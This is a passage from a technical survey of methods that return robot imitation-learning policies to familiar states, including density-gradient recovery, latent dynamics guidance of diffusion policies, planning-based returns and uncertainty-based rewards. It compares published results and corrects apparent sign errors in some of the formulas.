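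As printed, this formula does the opposite of what it is for. At d_min the delay is L, so the plan keeps the object still for all L steps just when the gripper is in place to move it. At d_max and beyond the delay is zero, and the object is supposed to set off while the gripper is still on its way. The slip isn't a single misplaced sign, because the accompanying text gives the same two end points. The delay that serves the stated purpose is

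D(d) = L (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min),

with the same rounding and limits. Take L = 16, d_min = 5 cm and d_max = 25 cm. For a gripper 20 cm away, the printed formula gives a delay of 4 steps and the corrected one gives 12.

A planner that freezes the object whenever the gripper reaches it would be unlikely to achieve the reported success rates, so the software may well use the corrected version. Anyone implementing the method should check the delay in the code, which is linked from Gao's CV, before copying the equation.

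### Results from unfamiliar object positions

Gao and colleagues tested the system on two simulated tasks and one real one. In Square, one of the simulated tasks, an arm has to pick up a square nut and drop it over a peg. The real task uses the bottle and the Franka arm. In each task, the object started on one side of the workspace in the demonstrations and on the other side in the OOD tests. The joint policy in the table combines the base policy and the recovery policy.

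| Task | Demonstrations | Base policy, OOD starts | Joint policy, OOD starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (simulated) | 100 | 10% | 93% |
| Square (simulated) | 200 | 0% | 80% |
| Bottle (real robot) | 115 | 0% | 70% |

The base policy's few successes in Push-T were mostly luck. The pusher sometimes started to the right of the block and happened to knock it back to the left, where the demonstrations were. With recovery, the pusher went round to the right side to push the block back. In Square, without recovery, the arm moved towards the nut but never reached it, which was the same failure as with the bottle.

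The paper's advertised improvement of 77.7% is a difference in percentage points. The joint policy's average success rate over the three tasks is 81.0%, and the base policy's is 3.3%.

In the bottle task, the joint policy succeeded in 70% of trials from OOD starts, while the base policy succeeded in 60% from familiar starts. Gao and colleagues suggest that recovery moves the bottle to where the training data is densest, whereas a familiar start may lie anywhere in the region the data covers. They may be right, but they report the number of OOD starts only for Push-T, which had 30. If the bottle experiment had ten trials per condition, the two policies differed by a single successful trial.

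The comparisons also don't show how much the density gradient itself contributes, because the only baseline is no recovery. A planner that moved the object in a straight line to the middle of the demonstrated region, using the same inverse policy, might have done as well.

Gao and colleagues then used the recovery policy to produce training data. They started Push-T from 100 OOD positions, let the recovery policy push the block until its density reached the threshold, and recorded the images and actions. They added the recordings to the original demonstrations and continued training the base policy. The retrained policy on its own succeeded from 80% of OOD starts, up from 10%, and from 97% of familiar starts, up from 90%.

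That is 13 points below the joint policy from OOD starts, but the retrained policy works from images alone and needs no pose estimator or object model while it runs. This makes the method attractive even to a builder who does not want a recovery system in the finished robot. A builder who keeps the recovery system alongside the retrained policy would have to refit the density that triggers recovery. The retraining data includes states that the old screen counted as OOD, so a density fitted only to the old demonstrations would trigger recovery in states the policy can now handle.

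### Planning towards the middle of the data

In *Neural Dynamics Augmented Diffusion Policy*, Wu, Chen and colleagues also move objects back into the demonstrated region, but without a density or an inverse policy. They train a diffusion policy on at most 30 demonstrations from closely spaced starting positions, which makes it reliable in a small region. A network trained on the robot's random movements around the object predicts how an action changes the object's state. When the object is outside the region, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that the network predicts will bring it to the average of the demonstrated starting positions.

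Aiming for the middle of the familiar region leaves room for error, since the object usually ends up somewhat off target and the base policy can still finish the task if the object is inside the region. Gao and colleagues' recovery stops as soon as the density passes the threshold, which may leave the object close to the region's edge. But the average starting position is a poor target if the demonstrations start from two separate areas, because it may fall in the gap between them.

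The results on real robots are counts of successful runs.

| Task | Diffusion policy alone | Planner alone | Planner, then diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a T-shaped block | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Hanging a mug | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Sweeping grains into a dustpan | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 8 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

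In the planner-only column, the planner had to complete the whole task. It inserted the block in only one of 40 attempts because random search rarely finds a precise sequence of contacts, which is why the demonstrations matter. Pushing the block roughly into place is much easier to plan.

The sweeping task would be impossible for Gao and colleagues' Object-Centric Recovery, because scattered grains have no single pose. Wu and colleagues can represent such material as a set of points sampled from its camera-measured surface, but their method needs additional interaction data that Object-Centric Recovery does not.

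### Moving the camera instead of the object

Some objects can't be moved back. A chest of drawers is too heavy, and a cup may have no clear path to the demonstrated region. *Sliding into Distribution* (SID; Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the object where it is and builds a base policy that is unaffected by the object's position in the room.

The robot is a UR5e arm with a depth camera on its wrist. The base policy receives the 3D points that the camera measures on the object and gripper, plus the width of the gripper's opening. Its actions are movements relative to the gripper's current pose. If the object and gripper shift together by half a metre, the policy's inputs and actions stay the same. Displacing the object therefore matters only if it changes the object's pose relative to the gripper, and the robot can change that pose by moving the gripper, just as it would if the gripper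 had been displaced.

The recovery policy is a network called a motion field. It takes the object's pose relative to the wrist camera and outputs the next step for the gripper, including any rotation. Let p be the object's position in the camera's frame and pⱼ its position in recorded state j. The distance between the current state x and the recorded state xⱼ is

d(x, xⱼ) = √( ‖p − pⱼ‖² / σ_p² + θⱼ² / σ_r² ),

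where θⱼ is the angle between the two orientations. The constants σ_p and σ_r determine how many centimetres count as much as a given number of degrees. The program finds the nearest recorded state x* and sets the step to

v = η(d) u,

where u is the unit vector from x towards x* and η(d) grows in proportion to the distance up to a maximum. Only the approach to the object supplies recorded states. After a grasp the object travels with the gripper, so their relative pose hardly changes and gives no direction to follow.

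This rule avoids the vanishing steps of a plain density gradient because the gripper takes large steps when it is far from the data and smaller ones as it gets closer. The rule also ignores how often the demonstrations visited a state, so the motion field points to the nearest recorded state even if the operator went there once by mistake, whereas a density gradient tends to favour states that many demonstrations share. Ma and colleagues use two demonstrations per task, which provide little density to estimate, so ignoring visit frequency makes little difference. The direction is close to that of mean shift with a very small h.

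To train the network, Ma and colleagues draw random poses from a bounded range and calculate the right step for each, which requires no further robot data. The published network takes the pose as input, so it learns a rule that the program could calculate directly. Ma and colleagues also tested a simpler method that repeatedly estimates the object's pose and moves towards one fixed demonstration pose. Each method succeeded in 63 of 75 trials, split evenly across three tasks. A version that estimated the pose only once, before moving, succeeded in 50. The repeated estimates therefore seem to account for the gain, and a system with reliable pose estimates probably doesn't need the learned field. The field might still be useful if a later version could take images or point clouds as input.

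The motion field brings the gripper only roughly into place, so the base policy has to tolerate small errors. Ma and colleagues turn two demonstrations into 100 by shifting the measured points on the object as if the camera had been elsewhere and changing the recorded actions to match. Without these artificial examples, average success over six tasks fell from 89.7% to 3.7%. Recovery would be of little use to a base policy that tolerates so little error.

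Ma and colleagues built two versions of the system. The open-loop version runs the motion field until its steps become very small and then leaves the base policy in control. The closed-loop version gives the base policy's network an extra output that estimates whether the current view is in-distribution. If the view is judged out-of-distribution, the motion field takes over again. If the pose estimate is also doubtful, the arm rises to a fixed position from which the camera has a better view.

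The tests covered six tasks, including opening a drawer, pouring water and hanging a cup on a rack. The table gives success rates averaged across the tasks, with each task's rate based on 50 trials. The MT3 method estimates the object's pose once and retrieves a matching demonstration from memory.

| Method | Demonstrations per task | OOD starts, six tasks | Disturbed during the run, four tasks |
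|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 7% | 75% |
| MT3 | 10 | 64% | 2% |
| SID, open-loop | 2 | 85% | 43% |
| SID, closed-loop | 2 | 90% | 85% |

For π0.5, OOD means outside the area in which Ma and colleagues collected its demonstrations. Inside that area, it succeeded in 79% of trials. They kept it within that area for the disturbance tests, so its 75% comes from an easier test than SID's 85%. The two versions of SID still performed clearly differently under disturbance. If someone moves the object after the base policy has taken over, the open-loop version cannot return to the motion field.

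The success rate also falls in long tasks with delicate contact. In a six-stage coffee-making routine that ended with stirring, the robot completed 14 of 25 trials.

### Limits of working from the object's pose

Object-Centric Recovery and SID both depend on a pose estimator, which needs a three-dimensional model of the object. Gao and colleagues assume that the object is rigid, because a towel or a pair of scissors has no fixed set of keypoints that a single pose could locate. Transparent or shiny surfaces, fast movements, and a gripper covering the object can all disrupt the estimate. Covering the object is hard to avoid when the robot has to hold it to bring it back.

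A new object of the same kind lowers the success rate even when the task stays the same. Ma and colleagues trained the closed-loop system to put one object into a box, then tried three others that were progressively less similar to it. The system succeeded in 22 of 25 trials with the original object and in 17, 11 and 6 with the others. Both methods also do not account for obstacles, and neither does the gripper's density gradient.

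A more basic limit is that Object-Centric Recovery measures familiarity by the object's pose, while the base policy works from a camera image. Gao and colleagues argue that if every part of the scene returns to the training distribution, the images will too, but their system returns only the object. A bottle in the middle of the demonstrated region has a high density even if the lights are off, a second bottle stands next to it, or the gripper is somewhere it never was in the demonstrations. The base policy then gets control in a situation it may not be able to handle. The system can also intervene unnecessarily, when the bottle is just outside the region but the policy could have picked it up unaided.

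An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that a policy's success after recovery can depend heavily on its camera view. They trained two base policies on the same 50 demonstrations, one with images from the wrist camera and the other with images from a fixed camera beside the robot. In both cases, the motion field brought the gripper to a familiar pose relative to the object. The wrist-camera policy succeeded in 80% of trials and the fixed-camera policy in 26%. After recovery, the wrist camera's view resembled the demonstrations, but the fixed camera still showed the object in an unfamiliar place.

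SID's closed-loop version comes closer to checking whether the base policy's input is familiar, because it estimates familiarity from the same measured points that the policy uses. But the unfamiliar examples in its training are all views from displaced camera positions, so the training doesn't teach it to recognise a new or badly segmented object as unfamiliar.

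## Steering actions with a learned dynamics model

Most of the recovery methods described so far require knowing in advance how an action changes the quantities that must return to familiar values. When those quantities are codes from an ordinary image encoder, the designer has no rule for how actions change them. A learned dynamics model can instead predict the code that a candidate action will lead to, and the robot can favour actions whose predicted codes are close to those of expert images.

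Sun and Song built Latent Policy Barrier (LPB) on this idea. The base policy, a diffusion policy, still generates every action, but when the robot is out of distribution, the dynamics model corrects the last few denoising steps.

### Predicting where actions lead

Sun and Song first train the base policy on demonstrations alone. Its encoder turns the camera image into a code z, and the rest of the network turns z into a chunk A of 16 or 32 future actions. The robot executes about half of the chunk and then plans again. They then freeze the encoder and train a second network, the dynamics model d, to predict the code at the end of the chunk. Training minimises

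Σ ‖d(zₜ, Aₜ) − zₜ₊ₕ‖²

over recorded chunks, where h is the number of steps predicted ahead. If the encoder could still change, it could make this loss zero by giving every image the same code.

Demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a dynamics model trained only on them would have little information about what happens off the demonstrated path. Sun and Song collect data on such states by running partly trained versions of the base policy. For Transport, a simulated task in which one arm hands a hammer to another, they saved the policy after 70 rounds of training and every 50 rounds after that, up to 270, then ran each of the five versions 30 times. The early versions make a wide range of mistakes, while the late ones make mistakes much like those of the finished policy.

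Nobody has to sort these 150 runs into successes and failures, because a run in which the robot drops the hammer, though a bad example of how to do the task, still accurately shows what the actions led to.

### Guided denoising

In the simulated tasks, the diffusion policy denoises each chunk in 100 steps. Let Aᵏ be the chunk with k steps to go and ε(Aᵏ) the network's estimate of the noise in it. LPB changes this estimate to

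ε̂ = ε(Aᵏ) + η √(1 − ᾱₖ) ∇δ(d(z, Aᵏ)).

Here d(z, Aᵏ) is the code that the dynamics model predicts for the chunk, and δ is that code's latent OOD score, defined as its squared distance to the nearest expert code. The gradient ∇δ is the rate at which the score changes with each number in the chunk. The constant η sets the strength of the correction and is between 0.05 and 0.2 in the simulated tasks. The noise schedule fixes ᾱₖ, and 1 − ᾱₖ is the variance of the noise that Aᵏ still contains.

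The next denoising step subtracts a multiple of ε̂ from the chunk. Adding the gradient to the noise estimate therefore moves the chunk in the direction that lowers the score. The square root cancels a matching factor in the denoising formula, which leaves a shift of

−η (1 − αₖ) / √αₖ · ∇δ,

where 1 − αₖ is the variance of the noise added at step k during training. This is small in the last steps, so the correction adjusts the action without replacing it.

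The published formula has a minus sign where the one above has a plus. A minus is correct when guiding the robot towards a high reward, but when the formula uses a distance to the expert data, a minus would steer the robot away from that data. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* reprints the formula with the minus. Since steering improved the results in both papers, their code probably uses the correct sign, but anyone implementing the method should check that the distance falls when guidance is on.

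The gradient also shows how this method relates to the earlier ones. By the chain rule,

∇δ = 2 Jᵀ(ẑ − z*),

where ẑ is the predicted code, z* is the nearest expert code and J records how much each number in ẑ changes with each number in the chunk. Suppose raising the arm by 1 cm increases the first number in the code by 3 and decreases the second by 1, and ẑ exceeds z* by 6 in the first number and falls short of it by 2 in the second. The gradient is then 2(3 · 6 + 1 · 2) = 40 per centimetre. It is positive, so guidance lowers the arm, and lowering it by 2 cm would match the expert code exactly. With an equivariant encoder, J would be the identity matrix for each action, and the correction would point straight at the nearest expert code. The dynamics model supplies J when the encoder has no such structure.

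LPB applies the correction only when the latent OOD score of the current image exceeds a threshold, and only in the last 10 denoising steps. Before then, the action chunk is mostly noise, and the model's predictions for it could be poor. The number of steps was not critical, since guidance over the last 35 still improved on the base policy in Transport. The guidance strength η matters more, with performance dropping slightly once it reached 0.3.

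### Results with few demonstrations

Sun and Song tested LPB with base policies trained on little data. They kept 20% of the available demonstrations, about 40 per task, except in Libero-10, where one policy learned ten tasks from 50 demonstrations each. Tool-Hang, the hardest task, requires the robot to insert a hook into a base and hang a tool on it. The table gives success rates averaged over three saved versions of each policy, with 50 starting conditions.

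| Task | Base policy | Retrained on all runs | Retrained on successful runs | LPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool-Hang | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

LPB uses extra runs that the base policy does not, so a fairer comparison is the same policy retrained on the successful runs. Retraining achieved more than half of LPB's average gain. It requires a person or program to judge which runs succeeded, but the finished robot needs no dynamics model. LPB's clearest advantage over retraining was in Tool-Hang, where even successful runs contain clumsy movements that a precise policy should not copy. CCIL, which adds computed corrections to the demonstrations, reached 63% on Square but only 14% on Tool-Hang.

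LPB also held up best when Sun and Song added random noise to the actions in Transport, with a probability of up to 0.4 at each step. In Tool-Hang, its advantage over the base policy was largest when the policy was trained on up to 60% of the demonstrations, and narrowed as the share approached 100%. Training the dynamics model on more runs helped, up to about 300.

### What the ablations show

Sun and Song then replaced parts of the method one at a time.

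| Version | Transport | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 68% | 27% |
| LPB | 85% | 39% |
| Sampling-based planning instead of guided denoising | 80% | 32% |
| Direct gradient descent on the actions | 73% | 26% |
| Dynamics model trained on noisy demonstrations | 73% | 30% |
| Dynamics model trained on noisy runs of the finished policy | 71% | 30% |

Direct gradient descent uses the same model and score as LPB, yet it gained little in Transport and nothing in Tool-Hang. An optimiser free to choose any action can find one that the model wrongly predicts will lead to a familiar state. In guided denoising, the policy network keeps pulling the action chunk towards actions like the expert's, whose outcomes the model also predicts most accurately. Planning by sampling also stays close to the policy, but it can only choose among the actions it samples.

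The lower rows show that the kind of mistake in the training data matters. Adding random noise to good demonstrations or to a finished policy produces deviations, but most of them differ from the ones an imperfect policy makes. Using runs of unfinished policies also means the designer doesn't have to choose how much noise to add.

The choice of encoder made as much difference as the choice of optimiser. With the base policy's own encoder, LPB succeeded in 65% of runs in Square and 85% in Transport. With DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, it succeeded in 61% and 79%. With an encoder trained to reconstruct the image, it succeeded in 47% and 68%, which is worse than no steering in Square and no better in Transport. Training an encoder to reconstruct images makes it record everything visible, including the background, so two images can have codes that are far apart even if they require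 the same action.

The policy's encoder, however, learned only from demonstrations, so its codes may be wrong elsewhere. Reichlin and colleagues avoided this weakness with their exploratory trajectories. The dynamics model partly compensates because it learns from the extra runs how the codes behave off the demonstrated path, but it cannot distinguish two situations to which the encoder has given the same code.

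### Arranging cups and fitting a belt

In the first of two real tasks, an ARX5 arm with a wrist camera had to turn a cup so that the handle faced right, pick it up and place it on a saucer. The base policy was publicly released and had been trained on 1,447 demonstrations from many settings, not including the test room. Because no partly trained versions were available, Sun and Song ran the finished policy 80 times from unusual poses and added 40 recordings of a person moving a handheld gripper around.

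Each policy was tested in 20 trials under each starting condition. LPB did as well as the base policy when the camera could see both the cup and the saucer at the start, and substantially better when it could see neither. In one trial where neither was visible, the base policy kept moving in the wrong direction until a joint reached its limit. With guidance, the camera tilted down until the objects came into view, and the policy could then finish the task. The correction had no explicit goal of searching for the cup, but expert images show a table with objects on it, so actions that move the camera toward such a view lower the score.

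The other task was to stretch a rubber belt around two pulleys with a UR5 arm. Sun and Song collected 200 demonstrations, all starting from the same robot pose, and 400 runs of unfinished policies starting from random poses and board positions. In 40 trials with varied starts, the base policy succeeded in 22 (55%) and LPB in 30 (75%). Both policies faced the same starts, which makes the comparison fairer, but the eight-trial difference could still be partly luck.

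Collecting data like these 400 runs takes more work on a real robot than in simulation. It requires no demonstrations or labels, but someone has to put the belt back each time.

### Planning a return by sampling

Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, had earlier combined a cloned policy with a planner that returns the robot to expert states. Their method, POIR, works with any policy that outputs an action, since it doesn't depend on denoising. At each step the program imagines 4,000 short futures. In each one it takes the action the cloned policy suggests, adds random noise, predicts the next state with a dynamics model, and repeats this until it has a plan of five actions. It scores a plan by

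R = −Σ min ‖ŝ − s_e‖,

where ŝ is a predicted state, the minimum runs over all expert states s_e and the sum runs over the five steps. The robot executes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

The policy and the dynamics model are each an ensemble of 27 networks. Different plans use different members, which makes the plans more varied. Two other versions of POIR replace the distance with the disagreement among the networks.

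Cideron and colleagues trained POIR on 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, putting a can in a bin, and Square. They then spread the arm's starting positions up to 20 times as widely as in the demonstrations. When the spread was five times the original, POIR's success rate in the can task was 20–30% higher than that of the averaged cloned policies, even though its dynamics model was trained only on demonstrations.

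The gains were larger after the program took another 500,000 steps in the new conditions and kept retraining the dynamics model on them. At the widest spread, POIR succeeded in nearly 60% of the can runs, about 50 percentage points more than the cloned policies. The cloned policies could not learn from the extra steps, so the comparison shows the value of continued learning as well as planning.

POIR also retried failed grasps, while the cloned policy carried on as if it were holding the object. A raised gripper with the can still on the table resembles no expert state at that stage, which probably explains why plans to grasp again scored better. Without the cloned policy's suggestions, however, the planner failed in every run. Direct gradient descent also failed in LPB's ablation, since both searches need the base policy to keep them among sensible actions.

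POIR takes 10 to 14 measured quantities as its state, so a robot with only a camera would also need an encoder. Comparing each predicted state with every expert state slows it to five decisions a second on the hardware Cideron and colleagues used, or ten with the disagreement scores. They tested it only in simulation.

### When the predictions are wrong

LPB's benefit has not carried over to every setup. In *ReGuide*, Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) reran it on three simulated tasks and found almost no gain. They used 2,500 runs for each policy, compared with the original 150. The table also includes their own form of guidance and a policy they retrained on successful guided runs.

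| Task | Demonstrations | Base policy | LPB | Their guidance | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 30 | 56.3% | 56.1% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Transport | 10 | 46.6% | 48.4% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
| Tool-Hang | 80 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 23.3% |

Part of the disagreement may be chance. Sun and Song's nine-point gain in Square is small for 150 runs per policy, but their 17-point gain in Transport is hard to explain that way. The setups also differed. Lin and colleagues trained the dynamics model on runs of the base policy and do not mention using unfinished versions of it. Their Tool-Hang policy was far weaker than Sun and Song's despite having twice as many demonstrations, so guidance had little competent behavior to steer back to. This does not explain the disagreement in Square, where the two base policies were equally good. A builder should therefore test LPB on their own policy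 before relying on the published gains.

Lin and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the method. The nearest expert code may belong to the wrong stage of the task, for example when an empty gripper passes the same place before and after a delivery. They therefore divide the demonstrations into stages and guide the robot only towards codes from the current one. LPB also feeds the dynamics model half-denoised chunks, although the model learned from clean ones. The policy's noise estimate gives a quick guess at the finished chunk,

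Â⁰ = (Aᵏ − √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε(Aᵏ)) / √ᾱₖ,

and Lin and colleagues compute the gradient for that guess instead.

The remaining weakness is that the dynamics model is itself out of distribution far from its training data, where its gradient may be worthless. Lin and colleagues therefore switch guidance off when the predicted code is too far from the expert codes, as well as when it is close enough. In Transport, guidance with only the lower distance limit added 1.4 points to the success rate, and adding the upper limit raised the gain to 4.4 points. But the upper limit is a drawback for a recovery method, because the robot gets no help in the states farthest from the expert data.

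*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) corrects the predictions instead of switching guidance off. After every action, the camera shows where the robot ended up. The program keeps a running estimate z̄ of the code and adds a share of the estimate's error, zₜ − z̄ₜ, to the next prediction. It then advances z̄ with the corrected prediction. If the model's predictions fall short by 1 unit at every step and the share is one half, the correction is 0 at first, then 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and it approaches the missing 1 without any retraining. The correction works only if the model's error stays fairly steady, and a sudden contact can change the error faster than the correction can follow.

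An and colleagues also give more weight to numbers in the code that respond to actions, so that a change of lighting affects the correction less. They tested the method on seven simulated tasks with unusual starting poses, four of which also had changed lighting, layouts or other conditions. The base policy succeeded in 40% of runs, guidance in the style of LPB in 45%, and the full method in 52%.

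In tests on real robots, the arm started in abnormal poses, with 20 trials per condition. Using guidance, feedback and weighting together raised the base policy's success rate from 40% to 80% at putting a peach in a box and from 20% to 70% at opening a drawer. From normal starting poses, results with and without these additions differed by only one trial in each task.

### Training the model on avoidance motions

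A different remedy is to train the dynamics model on the disturbances the robot will meet. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* does this for an RB10 arm that works near people. Proximity sensors on the arm detect an approaching obstacle, and the RMPflow controller combines the policy's target with a movement away from the obstacle. The policy often stalls after such a movement.

To collect training data, the researchers ran unfinished policies while obstacles approached at unpredictable moments. RMPflow produced the dodge, and if the policy could not continue afterwards, an operator steered the arm until it could. The researchers trained only the dynamics model on these recordings, so that it learned how the codes change during a dodge and on the way back. The base policy never trained on them, so it did not pick up any clumsiness in the operator's steering.

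In each trial, the arm started in one of eight poses typical of the end of a dodge and had to complete a pick-and-place task. Each method had 10 trials per pose.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 25.0% |
| LPB, model trained on runs of unfinished policies | 63.8% |
| LPB, model trained on avoidance and return | 91.3% |

The middle row is good evidence that LPB works in its original form on a different robot and in a different laboratory from Sun and Song's. The increase from 63.8% to 91.3% shows how much the model's training data can matter. The new recordings contained both dodges and human-guided returns, so the result does not show which of them made the difference.

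In one unguided run, the arm left the demonstrated path and never completed the task, even though the score eventually dropped below the guidance threshold of 10 and settled at 8. The two guided runs that started in the same pose reached much lower scores.

### Learning the long-term risk of an action

LPB looks only one chunk ahead. In work with a many-fingered hand, an action can loosen a grip slightly now and cause a drop much later. Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, replace the dynamics model with a Q-function, a network that estimates the total future reward after taking a given action in a given state. The reward after each step is

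r = −(log U(s′) − μ) / σ + r_task,

where U(s′) is an anomaly score that is high when the new state s′ is unlike the training data. The mean μ and standard deviation σ put the score on a standard scale, and r_task is a similarly scaled reward for success. Rewards count for 1% less with each step into the future, so events about a hundred steps ahead still affect the estimate.

During denoising, the program adds the gradient of the Q-function with respect to the action, much as LPB adds the gradient of its score. The Q-function only has to estimate how well an action will turn out, which may be easier than predicting the next image when many fingers touch an object. To limit the influence of wrong estimates, the program trains five Q-functions and lowers the estimate where they disagree.

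Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on Adroit, a set of four simulated hand tasks, with and without random noise in the actions. DynaGuide, an older method related to LPB, uses a dynamics model to steer actions towards desired task outcomes.

| Method | Normal conditions | Noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 60% | 41% |
| LPB | 64% | 47% |
| Q-function with task reward only | 66% | 50% |
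| DynaGuide | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

GUARD had an advantage over LPB because its training included a reward for task success. That reward alone raised the base policy's success by only six points, so the anomaly score clearly contributed. But the comparison lacks a Q-function trained on the anomaly score alone, which would be the closest counterpart to LPB and would show how much of the gain comes from looking further ahead.

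GUARD also needs many practice runs. Each Adroit task used 800 runs of the base policy, then 3,600 of the steered policy. Gupta and colleagues gave the same amount of data to the baselines that learn from practice. For a real Allegro hand, they did all the training in simulation and ran 20 trials of each policy on the robot.

| Screwdriver task | Base policy | GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous rotation | 20% | 60% |
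| Turning it upright, palm down | 70% | 95% |
| Turning it upright, palm up | 30% | 10% |

In the palm-up task, steering made the policy worse and raised the drop rate from 5% to 20%. The real screwdriver often rotated partway through in a way that rarely happened in simulation, and Gupta and colleagues think the Q-function therefore could not anticipate it. Because a wrong correction can be worse than no correction, a builder should test the policy with and without steering on the real robot before leaving steering on.

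### Limits of steering by prediction

Sun and Song state that LPB corrects only short-term deviations near the demonstrations. It steers the next chunk to end closer to an expert code, but some recoveries must begin by moving further away. An arm on the wrong side of a shelf must first back out, which may raise the score for several consecutive chunks. Guidance would resist that movement and could hold the arm against the shelf. Predicting further ahead might reveal a way around the shelf, but prediction errors also grow with the number of steps.

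Each task needs its own dynamics model. In simulation, training a model took up to a day on one graphics processor, and the cup task's model took about 36 hours on six. Sharing a model between tasks would spread the training time across them, but Sun and Song leave this to future work. An and colleagues point out that guidance also slows each decision, because the program has to run the dynamics model and compute a gradient at every guided denoising step.

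*Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (2026) uses no dynamics model. Before deployment, the researchers replay the demonstrations through the frozen policy and record the activity at one of its inner layers. During a run, a fixed mapping corrects the activity at that layer, reducing deviations according to how much each value varied in the demonstrations. This changes how the policy processes an unfamiliar image, but it does not plan a way out of the state that produced the image.

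LPB also needs the expert data while it runs, because its score is a distance to stored expert codes. Storing the data is rarely a problem, but developers may release a trained policy without its demonstrations, which leaves the builder with no expert codes to steer towards. The builder could record new demonstrations, but these would cover the states that the new operator visited, and the released policy may not be reliable there.

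## Minimising the policy's uncertainty

A recovery method can estimate epistemic uncertainty from the trained network itself, even when the demonstrations are unavailable. The designer adds an objective that favours states where several versions of the network agree.

Researchers first used objectives that minimise the policy's uncertainty to keep robots out of unfamiliar states. Kim and colleagues later used one in their method, SeRO, to bring simulated walking robots back from unfamiliar states to familiar ones.

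### Uncertainty as a penalty

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a small drone and a model car to avoid obstacles. Their network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of commands, and outputs a score f. The logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into a probability of collision. To estimate uncertainty, they trained several networks on random resamples of the data, which is called bootstrapping, and ran each one repeatedly with different random units switched off, which is called dropout. The program then computes a cautious probability,

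P = L(mean(f) + λ · std(f)),

and charges each plan a collision cost of P times the square of the robot's speed, up to a constant.

Suppose the mean score is −3. If all the versions give this score, P is 5%. If their standard deviation is 2 and λ is 1, P rises to 27%, and the robot has to move about 2.4 times more slowly to keep the same collision cost. The program adds the spread before applying L because L shrinks the differences between scores when its output is near 0 or 1. For example, scores of −4 and −10 give probabilities less than two percentage points apart.

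In simulation, Kahn and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty with a constant. Small constants didn't make training safer, and a large one made the drone slow everywhere, so the uncertainty estimate must have contained information about the surroundings. The real drone crashed less often with the uncertainty term but took longer to approach its target speed. Slowing down makes an unfamiliar place less dangerous but doesn't move the robot out of it.

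Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, used uncertainty to train a driving policy from 45 minutes of motorway recordings. They first trained a dynamics model to predict the next image of the car's surroundings. They then trained the policy on the model's predictions, minimising

Σ [C(ŝ) + λU(ŝ)]

over several predicted states ŝ. C is the cost of driving badly, and U is the variance of the model's prediction over different dropout passes, summed over all its outputs.

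The policy trained without U never reached the end of the road segment, yet the model predicted a cost of only 0.05 for it. A policy trained with U succeeded in about 74% of runs, but its predicted cost was higher, at 0.13. Training without U had found actions for which the model's predictions were wrongly favourable. The uncertainty for those actions was 1,081, compared with 0.4 when the policy was trained with U. Sun and Song's direct gradient descent probably failed for the same reason.

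The penalty applies only during training. If another car forces the finished policy into an unfamiliar situation, nothing in the method brings it back.

### From uncertainty to a recovery reward

SeRO starts from a policy trained by reinforcement learning and retrains it in the unfamiliar state. The reward for recovery comes from a frozen copy of the original policy. The program feeds each new state through the copy's encoder N times with dropout. If fᵢⱼ is feature j in pass i and f̄ⱼ is its mean, the variance of that feature is

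vⱼ = (1/N) Σ (fᵢⱼ − f̄ⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the passes.

Some features vary more than others, so the program divides each variance by the largest value it has recorded for that feature during training. This gives a normalised uncertainty uⱼ. It then takes a weighted average in which each feature's weight is proportional to its own uncertainty:

d = Σ uⱼ² / Σ uⱼ

Kim and colleagues call d the uncertainty distance. With two features whose normalised uncertainties are 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5, but d is (0.81 + 0.01)/1.0 = 0.82. Weighting each uncertainty by its own size keeps a familiar feature from masking an unfamiliar one. This works less well with many features. With one at 0.9 and 99 at 0.1, d is only 0.17.

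After each action taken in an OOD state, the robot receives a reward of −d times a constant, where d is the value for the state it has just reached. In familiar states it receives the ordinary reward for its task. Freezing the copy matters because the policy being trained would gradually become more certain as the robot practised on its back. If the program measured d with that policy, lying still could eventually earn as much reward as getting up.

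Learning to get up can also erase the ability to run. Kim and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

(1 − d) · D(π‖π₀),

where D is the KL divergence between the action distributions of the retrained policy π and the original policy π₀ in the same state. At d = 0.82 the weight is 0.18, which leaves the robot free to try new movements. At d = 0.05 it is 0.95, so the robot has to act much as it did before.

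The normalisation breaks down if an unfamiliar state produces a variance above the recorded maximum, because d can then exceed 1, and the penalty turns into a bonus for abandoning the old skill. Updating the maximum keeps d in range but changes the reward for every other state. Capping each uⱼ at 1 is simpler, but makes all states beyond the cap look equally far away.

### What retraining restores

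The collapse described earlier for HalfCheetah and Ant affected all four walkers. Kim and colleagues had trained each one for a million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the average return, the total task reward in a run.

| Robot | Unfamiliar start | Return from normal starts | Return from unfamiliar starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Upside down | 11,896 | −635 |
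| Hopper | Lying face up | 3,411 | 758 |
| Walker2D | Lying face down | 4,070 | 576 |
| Ant | Upside down | 5,555 | 0.86 |

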